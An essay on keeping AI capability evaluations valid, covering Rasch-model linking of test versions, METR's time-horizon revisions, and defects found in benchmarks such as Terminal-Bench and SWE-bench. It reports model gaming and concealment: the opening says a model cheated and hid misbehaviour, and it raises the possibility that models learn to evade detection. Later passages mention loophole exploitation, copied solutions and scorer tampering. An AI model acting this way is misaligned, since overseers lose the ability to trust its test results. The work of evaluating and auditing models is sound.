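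GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't resolve this ambiguity, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

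Laboratories have a milder version of the problem. They validate their methods on blood with a known amount of a drug added, but blood from real patients can give different readings, for instance because the patients take other medicines. ICH therefore has them measure some of the real samples again on another day, at least 200 in a study with 3,000 samples. For the most common kind of method, two-thirds of the repeated measurements must be within 20% of the originals.

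The closest AI equivalent is to compare test results with records of what the model did in real work. Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and OpenAI gave METR information about incidents from this period. A regulator with the same access could look for types of behaviour that never appeared in its test. Reading and classifying the records would take weeks. After release there would be more records, from more varied users, but the comparison would take months and come too late to inform the release decision.

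Simulated users are a quicker substitute, but not a very reliable one. Caban describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing which language model played the customer altered the tested agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations also understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A regulator that relies on simulated users would also have to validate the simulation.

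### When verification is enough

A failed check doesn't always mean starting again. As with partial validation in the laboratory, the amount of new work should depend on what failed:

- If the scoring failed, the agency can repair the scorer, check it again and re-mark the stored transcripts. It has to rerun the tasks in which the model exploited a loophole.
- If the elicitation was inadequate, it can rerun the test with a better harness, provided that the permitted claim allows for one.
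- If the model was beyond the range, it can add harder items.
- If the construct has changed, it needs a full validation, because the old evidence is about something else.
- If behaviour in the test no longer represents behaviour in use, it needs a full validation for any claim based on a low score or on good behaviour, and it may need a different kind of evidence altogether.

A new permitted claim or a model outside the declared class also needs a full validation, even if every check succeeds. The agency should be ready to treat the first model of a new kind as outside the class. The first reasoning models might have passed all the quick checks on scoring and range, and the transcript method would still have misjudged them.

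Restarting validation does not have to take three years if the claim is narrow, but even a few months would be impractical if every other release required it.

Whether this approach can keep pace depends on how often a new model would break one of the method's assumptions, which no one has measured. If each of the five assumptions had a 95% chance of holding when the model changes, independently of the others, all five would hold 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The method would then work for only three or four new models on average before an assumption failed a check. For it to work for 18 or 19, each assumption would need a 99% chance of holding.

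The failures in 2026 suggest that scoring and elicitation are well below 99% for frontier models. A regulator can also repair these two fastest, so frequent failures there would delay it by weeks at a time rather than years. METR's experience is consistent with this. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed little more than confirmation, but about seven months later the standard method could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol.

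## Keeping scores comparable when the test items change

When the agency's hacking test becomes too easy for a model, adding harder programs is a fairly quick fix, but the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Suppose last year's best model broke into 60 of the 100 old programs and this year's best breaks into 62 of 100 new ones. The new model could be much more capable if the new programs are harder, or less capable if they are easier.

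When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed.

Testers can restore the comparison with an anchor, an item or model common to both versions of a test. If the agency runs last year's model on the new programs and that model breaks into only 45 of them, the new set is harder and a score of 62 is a real improvement. The agency could also keep 30 of the old programs in the new set and compare the two models on those. Both methods link the two versions, meaning they place the scores on one scale.

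Most leaderboards skip this step and average the scores they have. Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that a plain average treats all items as equally hard, which is almost never true. Kang (2026) finds in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* that averages produce substantially misleading rankings when items differ a lot in difficulty and not every system has taken every item. A test that keeps changing will usually meet both conditions.

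### Accuracy on a list and accuracy on a kind of task

Whether the agency needs anchors depends on what its score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

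Suppose a model always breaks into 80 of the hundred programs and never into the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. But the hundred programs are a sample of the programs the agency cares about, so the standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The true generalized accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and running the same hundred programs again would not narrow that range.

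Evaluators often report one figure without saying which quantity they mean. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual formula for the margin of error is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. NIST illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Two models can differ significantly on the questions in the set but not on the wider population of questions it represents. The agency could therefore say that one model beat another on its hundred programs without having good evidence that the model is better at hacking in general.

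The same analysis shows whether to spend money on more questions or more runs. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set about simple tables, the models were more consistent from run to run and the differences between questions were larger, so more questions would help most. On the set about whether arguments are logically valid, the models were less consistent on the same question, so repeated runs would help more than they would on the tables.

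The agency can compare generalized accuracy without anchors if it writes its new programs by the same rule as the old ones, because both sets then sample the same population. But the comparison is imprecise. With a hundred programs in each set and scores near 60%, a difference has to be at least about 14 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

It also depends on the rule producing equally hard programs each time. METR had no rigid selection criteria when it updated its suite, and it thinks the new tasks likely came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Asking item writers to keep the difficulty constant may not work either. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models that NIST tested.

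### The Rasch model

Item response theory replaces the writers' guesses with estimates from results. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which gives each model an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *β*:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(*β* − *θ*))

A model's chance of passing an item depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

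To place a new program on the scale, the agency runs it on reference models whose abilities it already knows. Suppose that a model of ability 1 passes 12% of the time and a model of ability 2 passes 27% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives:

*β* = *θ* − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The first model's results imply a difficulty of 1 + 1.99 and the second's imply 2 + 0.99, so the program's difficulty is about 3 by either estimate. If the two estimates had been far apart, the program would not fit the statistical model, perhaps because it tests something different from the other programs.

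A newer model of ability 3 would pass this program half the time and would average 94% on three old programs of difficulty −1, 0 and 1. When the agency switches from the old programs to new ones of difficulty 3, the model's raw score drops by 44 points, but its estimated ability should be 3 on both sets, within the margin of error.

That error is much larger on the old programs. Each attempt contributes information equal to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when the chance of passing is 50%, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total:

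| Difficulty of the three programs | Chance of passing each | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 and 1 | 98%, 95% and 88% | 0.17 | about 2.4 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 50% | 0.75 | about 1.15 |

The agency would need about 13 programs like the old ones to learn as much as it does from three hard ones. A hundred programs like the old ones would give a standard error of 0.42, while a hundred hard ones would give 0.20. In statistical terms, a saturated test still measures ability, but very inefficiently because it has become too easy.

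The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so two test versions analysed separately can have different zeros, and the anchors are needed to line them up. Last year's model scored 60% on the old programs and 45% on the new ones. If we treat the programs within each set as equally hard, the new set is 0.6 units harder on the Rasch scale. A model that scores 62% on the new set would score about 75% on the old one.

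Other versions of the theory add more numbers for each item, usually including its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. These versions often fit the data better, but their results are harder to explain. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability estimates because they failed items with different discrimination. A regulator that held back only one of them would have to defend the statistical model as well as the test.

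### Items that no reference model passes

The method fails for the items that a frontier test needs most. Suppose the agency writes a very hard program and the two reference models, with abilities 1 and 2, each fail it 40 times out of 40. The chance of getting that result depends on the program's difficulty:

| Assumed difficulty | Chance that all 80 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 87% |
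| 10 | 98% |

A higher assumed difficulty always fits the results better, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. The agency can conclude only that the difficulty is probably above 5, because an easier program would usually have produced at least one pass.

Testing the new model alone doesn't establish the program's difficulty. If the model passes the program half the time, its ability equals the program's difficulty, but both could be 6 or both could be 10. The agency needs some programs that the new model sometimes fails and an older model sometimes passes. When capability jumps so far that no such programs exist, no statistical technique can measure the jump.

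A reference model can be expected to pass an item about 3.7 units above its ability once in 40 attempts, and an item 6 units above its ability once in 400. Ten times as many attempts therefore extend the scale by only 2.3 units, so adding a stronger reference model is usually the better use of the money.

### Extending the scale on demand

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a system that adds items only when a new model needs them. A model's boundary is the difficulty at which it passes about half the time, where each attempt is most informative.

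They tried it on four kinds of behaviour, each with its own scale. In one, following instructions with constraints, each item combines one of 823 plain requests, such as a writing task, with up to three constraints, such as a length limit. More constraints generally make an item harder. Fixed templates assemble these items, which suit automatic checking, while the other three categories depend on a language model to write the items and judge the answers.

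The procedure has three steps:

1. Nine reference models attempt each candidate item 40 times. The item becomes an anchor if at least one of them passes between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 183 anchors, and a Rasch analysis gave each a fixed difficulty.
2. A new model takes a short adaptive test. After each item, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the anchor that would be most informative next.
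3. If the estimate falls outside the range of the reference models, a search looks for combinations of requests and constraints that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, which gives them difficulties on the existing scale, and the software estimates the new model's ability again.

The anchors' difficulties don't change in the third step, so results for earlier models remain valid.

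Wang and colleagues first checked whether the scale depended on any one reference model by removing each of the nine in turn and recalculating the difficulties. The order of the instruction-following anchors barely changed (the lowest rank correlation was 0.988), and the removed model's ability moved by at most 0.045 units. Individual item difficulties moved more, typically by 0.12 units and in one case out of twenty by more than 0.52. Across the four categories, the typical movement was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce if the Rasch model were correct, so an item's difficulty depends somewhat on which models are in the panel.

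They also tested the search, using the reference models as targets. It gave harder items to stronger models, with a rank correlation of 0.967. But the Rasch model's predicted pass rates for individual items typically differed from the observed ones by 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the target, whereas chance alone would account for about 8. Errors of this size are tolerable in an estimate that averages over 50 items, but they make the predicted pass rate for a single item unreliable.

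The most relevant test for a regulator used five models from families outside the panel. Four of them fell within the reference range for instruction following, and the short adaptive test differed from the full set of anchors by 0.24 units on average. That was enough to reverse the order of two models. On all 183 anchors, granite-4.1-8b scored 0.56 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.37, but on the short test they scored 0.06 and 0.50.

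Only Falcon-H1R-7B went beyond the range of the reference models. Its estimated ability was 1.38 on the original anchors, compared with 0.96 for the best reference model. After the search added 49 usable items, the estimate rose to 1.76 using those items with all the anchors, or to 1.99 using them with only the anchors from the short test. The stated standard errors were 0.028 and 0.037, so the first estimate moved by more than ten times its stated error.

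The likely reason is that those standard errors ignore uncertainty in the item difficulties. An error of 0.4 units is the difference between a 50% and a 60% chance of passing an item, which is tolerable for many purposes. But one model in one category is very little evidence about how well the extension works, and no independent measurement shows which of Falcon's three estimates is closest.

The distances were also short, with Falcon less than half a unit above the best reference model on the original anchors. All nine reference models are fairly small (4 to 72 billion parameters), and a frontier model could be so far above them that none would ever pass an item at its boundary. The agency would then have to add newer models to the panel in stages, each linked to the one before, and the errors of the links would accumulate. If each link had an independent error of 0.3 units, four links would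 give an error of 0.6, or 1.2 if the errors all went in the same direction.

The nine small models do have one advantage as anchors. They are open-weight, so a tester can download them and keep using them indefinitely, even if their developers stop offering them.

### Which items can serve as anchors

An anchor has to be equally hard in both versions of the test. If a program may have leaked, even a slight rewording can make it easier or harder, so the reworded program may not work as an anchor. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of the same questions in different languages and finds an average rank correlation of only about 0.5, both for the mathematics problems of MGSM and for MMLU. Translation is a bigger change than rewording, so this is probably close to a worst case, but the agency should still treat a reworded program as new until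 the reference models have attempted it.

When METR revised its suite, it left 102 of the old tasks unchanged, and these make up 45% of the new suite. For another 13, it changed only the listed human completion time. The models faced the same task in both versions, so these 13 could also serve as anchors for comparing success rates.

Anchors are also the items most at risk of contamination, because they stay in use the longest. If newer models have seen the anchors in training, the models' estimated abilities will be too high. The new items will then look harder than they are, because models with inflated ability estimates fail them, and every later model that passes them will get too much credit.

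A few items can have a large effect even without a leak. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the public tasks. Nearly all of the improvement over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the suite are all public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of task.

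Duolingo, the language-learning company, has far more experience with changing tests. It continuously adds new items to its English test. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe how the company can link one quarter's results to the next. Because an anchor's difficulty can change, they make a provisional link, drop the 10% of anchors that fit it worst, and repeat this up to five times. In the final link, they give more weight to anchors with more responses and less to the few that still fit poorly. They also calculate the link 200 times from different plausible values of the item difficulties, so that uncertainty about the link carries through to the scores.

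In a trial on a year of data, the resulting difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of the whole year. AI testers can screen anchors the same way, but Duolingo had hundreds of thousands of test-takers in each quarter, while Wang and colleagues had nine.

### METR's two versions

METR's revision is a rare chance to check a link between two versions of a frontier evaluation. Its January table gives the 50% horizon on both suites for seven models:

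| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

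If the new suite had raised every horizon by the same percentage, anyone could convert old results with one multiplication. In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tests this by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the new and old estimates. A slope of 1 would mean a constant percentage. Costa finds a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 10 on the old suite differ by a factor of 16 on the new one.

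The figures in METR's January table give a somewhat steeper slope of 1.26, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.45. Costa used METR's August data, which included a correction that lowered the horizons of strong models and tended to raise those of weak ones. That correction would flatten the line, which probably explains the difference. In both calculations, the new suite stretches the scale.

This evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because it comes almost entirely from the two GPT-4 models. Without them, the slope in METR's table is 1.03, and the new suite simply raises the other five horizons by about 23% on average. Costa left out one model at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but dropping one GPT-4 model leaves the other in place. The data from the other five models don't establish that the scale is unstretched either, because the interval for their slope runs from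 roughly 0.6 to 1.5.

Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's range for the March 2023 GPT-4 was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. He acknowledges this and suggests a method that allows for error in both measurements.

Seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa estimates that a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. To detect a 10% departure, METR would need about 31 models measured on both suites. It had measured only 33 models on its old suite, so it would have had to rerun nearly all of them. Costa also compares MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models, and estimates that detecting a 10% departure there would take about 23.

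Those numbers assume that the extra models are spread out like the existing ones. Choosing models across the whole range, including some between 9 and 56 minutes, where METR's table has none, could reduce the number needed. This is a reason to choose the anchor models before revising the test, while they are all still available.

Two versions of a test can differ by a roughly constant amount on one scale but not on another, so a tester who claims a constant difference has to say which scale it holds on. The slope between the two MMLU tests is close to 1 (0.976) when scores are converted to log-odds, the Rasch scale, but 1.312 when they are left as percentages.

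METR also changed its harness when it changed its tasks, which could have shifted the scores too. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old harness, but the effect on the horizons was small compared with that of the new tasks.

The choice of suite affects forecasts as well as individual results. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR's revision, which was intended to improve the measurement, thus raised the estimated growth rate by 26%. METR notes that the new figure is within the old one's margin of error, but that margin is meant for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

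### Human time as the scale, and a correction

METR's method resembles the Rasch model, with one difference that helps at the frontier. The chance that a model completes a task is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of *h* represents ability, and the logarithm of *t* represents difficulty. Because METR bases difficulty on how long people take, it can place a task on the scale even if no model has completed it. The agency could do the same by timing professionals on its hardest programs.

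However, human time is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, and METR's task times are noisy. In a post of 20 March, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of 4. The times for the tasks that appear longest are probably too high on the whole, since a task can rank among the longest partly because of error. METR's rough attempt to correct for noise lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR warns against relying on that figure.

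The same post explains that, until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly included a term that penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing the term cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though the tasks and the models' attempts at them had not changed.

Horizon estimates for strong models are sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve because the suite has few long tasks. METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its real performance, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's real failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

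Other curves that METR considers reasonable lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. One option gives all models the same steepness, as the Rasch model does, and of those METR tried, it best predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis. Nearly all of these alternatives stay within METR's published ranges, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The choice of curve could still matter to a regulator with a 10-hour limit, because it could move an estimate from 12 hours to 8.

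A change in the analysis can therefore make scores incomparable, just as a change in the items can. The first is much easier to fix if the tester has kept every result, because the tester can then recalculate old models' scores without running the models again. METR could do this, and it publishes its raw data and analysis code. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues generally for publishing results item by item. An outsider who has only total scores cannot link tests through shared items.

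### Too few models, too closely related

Psychologists developed item response theory for tests that thousands of people take. AI evaluations have far fewer test-takers and far more items than a human exam, and the models often fall into clusters of similar ability. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine how the theory performs in this setting. They simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four ways of estimating model ability and item difficulty.

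The older statistical methods could be too slow for large benchmarks. The methods that can handle them could give unreliable item difficulties and rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities do not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are normal at the frontier, where there are few leading models and several come from the same company.

If models from the same family tend to fail the same items, testing a second one adds little information. By a standard formula, nine models in three families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, provide about as much information as four or five unrelated models. Wang and colleagues' nine reference models come from four families.

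*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a larger panel of 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It finds that 1% to 3% of the questions are enough to predict how a model would do on all of them. This is good evidence that the theory can work for AI with enough models. A large panel helps less with an item that only the two or three best models in the world pass, because the other 190 or so all fail it and their results add almost no information about its difficulty.

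There is also some evidence that small panels of models can give stable difficulty estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates item difficulties from 12 models, then repeats the calculation 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The estimates hardly depended on any single model. Wang and colleagues found much the same with nine models.

These checks don't address the objection about related models. If all 12 share a weakness, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, the item difficulties will look stable whichever model is left out. The difficulties would shift only when a model without that weakness arrived, much as the first reasoning models upset the predictions from transcripts.

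A stricter check is to leave out a model family, or all the models from the most recent six months, and see whether the scale still predicts their results. The agency could run this check on models it has already tested, at almost no cost. If the scale built from older models predicts the newer ones' pass rates on harder programs, the agency has some reason to think those programs still measure the same skill. If the predictions fail, it shouldn't publish old and new scores on one scale, however many anchors they share.

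## Maintaining an evaluation suite after release

An anchor can become harder or easier even if nobody edits it. Suppose one of the agency's old programs downloads a library from the internet each time a test begins. If the library's developers fix the security hole that the test depends on, later models can't break in, and each loses a point for a reason unrelated to its skill.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a suite of tasks that models carry out through a computer's command line. They found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They call this backlog of repairs "benchmark maintenance debt" because the gap between scores and real capability grows until someone fixes the tasks.

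### How tasks go wrong

In 12 of the tasks, software packages, online services or web pages had changed since release. Such changes usually make a task harder, but they can also make it too easy. In one case, a broken installation left the scorer without the correct answer to compare against, so it passed outputs it should have failed. The average pass rate on that task fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

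Sixteen tasks had instructions that didn't match the scoring. A fault like this is there from the start, but testers may not notice it until models find a correct solution that the task's writer didn't think of. On one programming task, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers changed only the scoring tests.

Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or computing power because the task writers based the limits on their own use. Some tasks had more than one defect. Time limits still affect scores on the repaired version, where more than half of the failed attempts ended because time ran out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with Terminal-Bench's own harness than with OpenAI's, but most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. Evaluators therefore need generous limits as well as a good harness to support a claim that a model can't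 break into a system.

### The Terminal-Bench audit

Version 2.0 had gone through human review, AI-assisted checks and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues built a workflow to sort through such reports and look for other defects:

1. An AI agent collects the task's files, transcripts of earlier attempts and users' complaints. It organises this evidence without judging it.
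2. A second agent applies a fixed set of criteria. It labels the task as sound or defective, points to the fault and proposes a repair.
3. A third agent reruns the reference solution, which is an answer known to be correct, and challenges the label. The auditing agents were poor at spotting outside changes on their own, but a reference solution that no longer passes is hard to miss.
4. The maintainers decide what to change. The agents can only make proposals.

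The maintainers released the 28 repairs as version 2.1 in May 2026. Of the repaired tasks, 11 had already appeared in an audit by the Chinese developer Z.ai, five came from other public reports, and 14 were new (two tasks appeared in more than one source).

The workflow flagged 35 tasks, and the maintainers repaired 20 of them, a precision of 57.1%. It caught 20 of the 28 repaired tasks, a recall of 71.4%. Flagging 35 tasks at random would have caught about 11 of the 28.

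The workflow helped create the list of repairs used to score it, so neither figure comes from an independent test. A flag gave the maintainers a reason to look at a task, and any task whose defect everyone missed counts as sound. Both effects inflate the recall. The precision could be wrong in either direction, since some of the 15 flagged tasks that the maintainers left alone may have real defects.

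A fairer test used 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and people then reviewed all 34, including those it had passed. They confirmed 12 of the 14 flags. With only 14 flagged tasks, the true precision could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The reviewers also found defects that the workflow had missed, such as a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers.

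### Ranks and safety thresholds

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on both versions. The rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. Some of this agreement comes from the 61 of 89 tasks that are the same in both versions.

The scores changed more. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points with Anthropic's own harness and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. By the paper's per-task figures, the repairs raised the average score by about four points, and five tasks account for more than three of those points.

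Someone choosing a coding model can accept that, but a regulator with a threshold may not be able to. Suppose the regulator restricts any model that breaks into at least 60% of its programs. A model that scores 52% is unrestricted, but if repairs like these raise its score by 12 points, it will be restricted at 64%, even if its rank stays the same.

Most of the errors on Terminal-Bench made agents look weaker than they were. Such errors are dangerous when a test is used to claim that a model can't do something. If defects made 30 of the agency's hundred programs impossible to break into, a model that should have succeeded on 13 would score about 9, and the agency would clear it under a rule that allows fewer than 10.

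The agency can't safely correct old scores with a formula either. A straight line fitted to the 19 results predicts that an agent with 50% on the old version would score about 54% on the new one, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above the line's prediction for it. When a model's score is near a threshold, the agency has to retest the model or rescore its stored attempts. If the agency set the threshold from known models' scores, it has to repeat that step with their scores on the new version.

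### Why defects come to light late

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults. A model has to repair each one, and hidden tests check the result. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, then chose the 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* links the work to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

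Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description.

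That percentage applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, but it amounts to 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the highest score without cheating would be about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

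The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Even by the lower count of broken tasks, sound tasks could supply at most 72.6 points of that 80.3% record, so at least 7.7 points must have come from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are too lenient, or if it guesses or copies the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

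FrontierMath's error rate also turned out to be far higher than early checks suggested. Epoch AI reported that mathematicians found errors in about 1 in 20 problems when they gave a random sample a second review. In its June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. That is about eight times the earlier estimate, although the two reviews may not have counted the same things as errors. Scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary by the news aggregator Backlist.

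All three suites had been in use for months before anyone knew how many of their items were faulty. One reason is that a broken task and a very hard task look the same while models fail both, so the defects become obvious just as the suite has little room left to measure improvement. Suppose 16 of a hundred tasks are impossible. A model that solves 20% of the sound tasks fails about 83 tasks, and only 19% of those failures are due to broken tasks. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 20, and 79% of those failures are due to broken tasks.

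A regulator can't wait that long, but it could pay skilled people to complete the hardest items before anyone relies on the scores, giving them only the instructions and tools that the models get. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) had two people independently complete each of the 108 office and desktop tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. The team then ran several frontier models and checked for scoring that was too strict or too lenient.

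Justin Bauer, a contributor to Terminal-Bench, writes in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that a small number of tasks in version 3.0 passed every check before launch even though they were impossible to solve as written. He found them only by studying the hardest tasks again later.

### Refreshing, repairing and retiring

A maintainer who knows that a suite is decaying can add new items, repair the old ones or withdraw the suite.

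| Policy | Example | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add fresh items | LiveCodeBench, LiveBench | Scores from contamination | Direct comparison with old scores |
| Repair and version | Terminal-Bench | The link between the score and the skill | A fixed score for each model |
| Retire | SWE-bench Verified | Users from misleading scores | The historical record, and any threshold based on it |

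New tasks are the best defence against memorised answers, but they don't fix older tasks that have stopped working, and each new batch can introduce faults. If a quarter of the agency's programs are new every year and nobody finds their defects for 18 months, the suite will always contain some programs that nobody has properly checked.

Repairing good tasks keeps them in use, but contamination gets worse the longer they stay. When a task's instructions and scoring don't match, the maintainers also have to choose which to change. Z.ai usually changed the instructions to state what the scorer checks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the scorer to accept any correct solution, because telling a model what the scorer checks reveals part of the answer. The agency would face the same choice if its scorer accepted only one way of breaking into a program.

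Some decay is preventable. *OSWORLD 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 online services, including email and banking, so changes to the real sites can't break the tasks. However, the copies may gradually become less like the services people use.

Retiring a suite is the right choice when the remaining differences between scores mostly reflect errors in the test or memorized answers. But users then need a replacement immediately, and it may not have been properly audited, as happened with SWE-bench Pro. An agency that has written a score from one suite into its rules must also set a new threshold before switching to another.

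Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks at release. For version 4.0, the maintainers repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Of the eight, two had become too easy, two had public solutions, two made models refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Some of these removals would be risky in a safety test. The agency may want to test the requests that models refuse, so it should keep those tasks and ask the developer for a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Removing easy tasks also lowers scores. If the agency dropped 20 programs that every model can break into, a model that had broken into 60 out of 100 would have 40 out of 80. Its score would fall from 60% to 50%, below the agency's threshold, although its ability had not changed.

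### Cost and control

Human review takes a lot of time. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took two hours, ten engineers would need about seven weeks, which is roughly how long the median leading model stays in the lead.

Maintainers can update a benchmark without rerunning every task. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* sets out a rule for each kind of change. If a change doesn't affect scores, the maintainers reuse the old results. If it affects only the scoring, they regrade the stored work. They run the model again only if its instructions, environment or resources have changed. By my count of the repairs in version 2.1, these rules would require new runs for 17 of the 89 tasks.

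Regrading is also the only way to correct the score of a model that its developer has withdrawn. The tester needs a complete record of what the model produced and a scorer that can run separately from the model's workspace. Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced that separation, which also makes it harder for a model to tamper with the scoring.

Maintenance also needs someone with a reason to do it. Terminal-Bench notes that people who build benchmarks want developers to adopt their work and don't want to advertise its flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently audits the whole benchmark and judges 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

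Developers often help fund evaluation suites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai help pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs, and the suite tests their models. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions, owns them and can see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Retiring a suite can also serve a developer's interests, because a contaminated test can make its rivals look better, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out.

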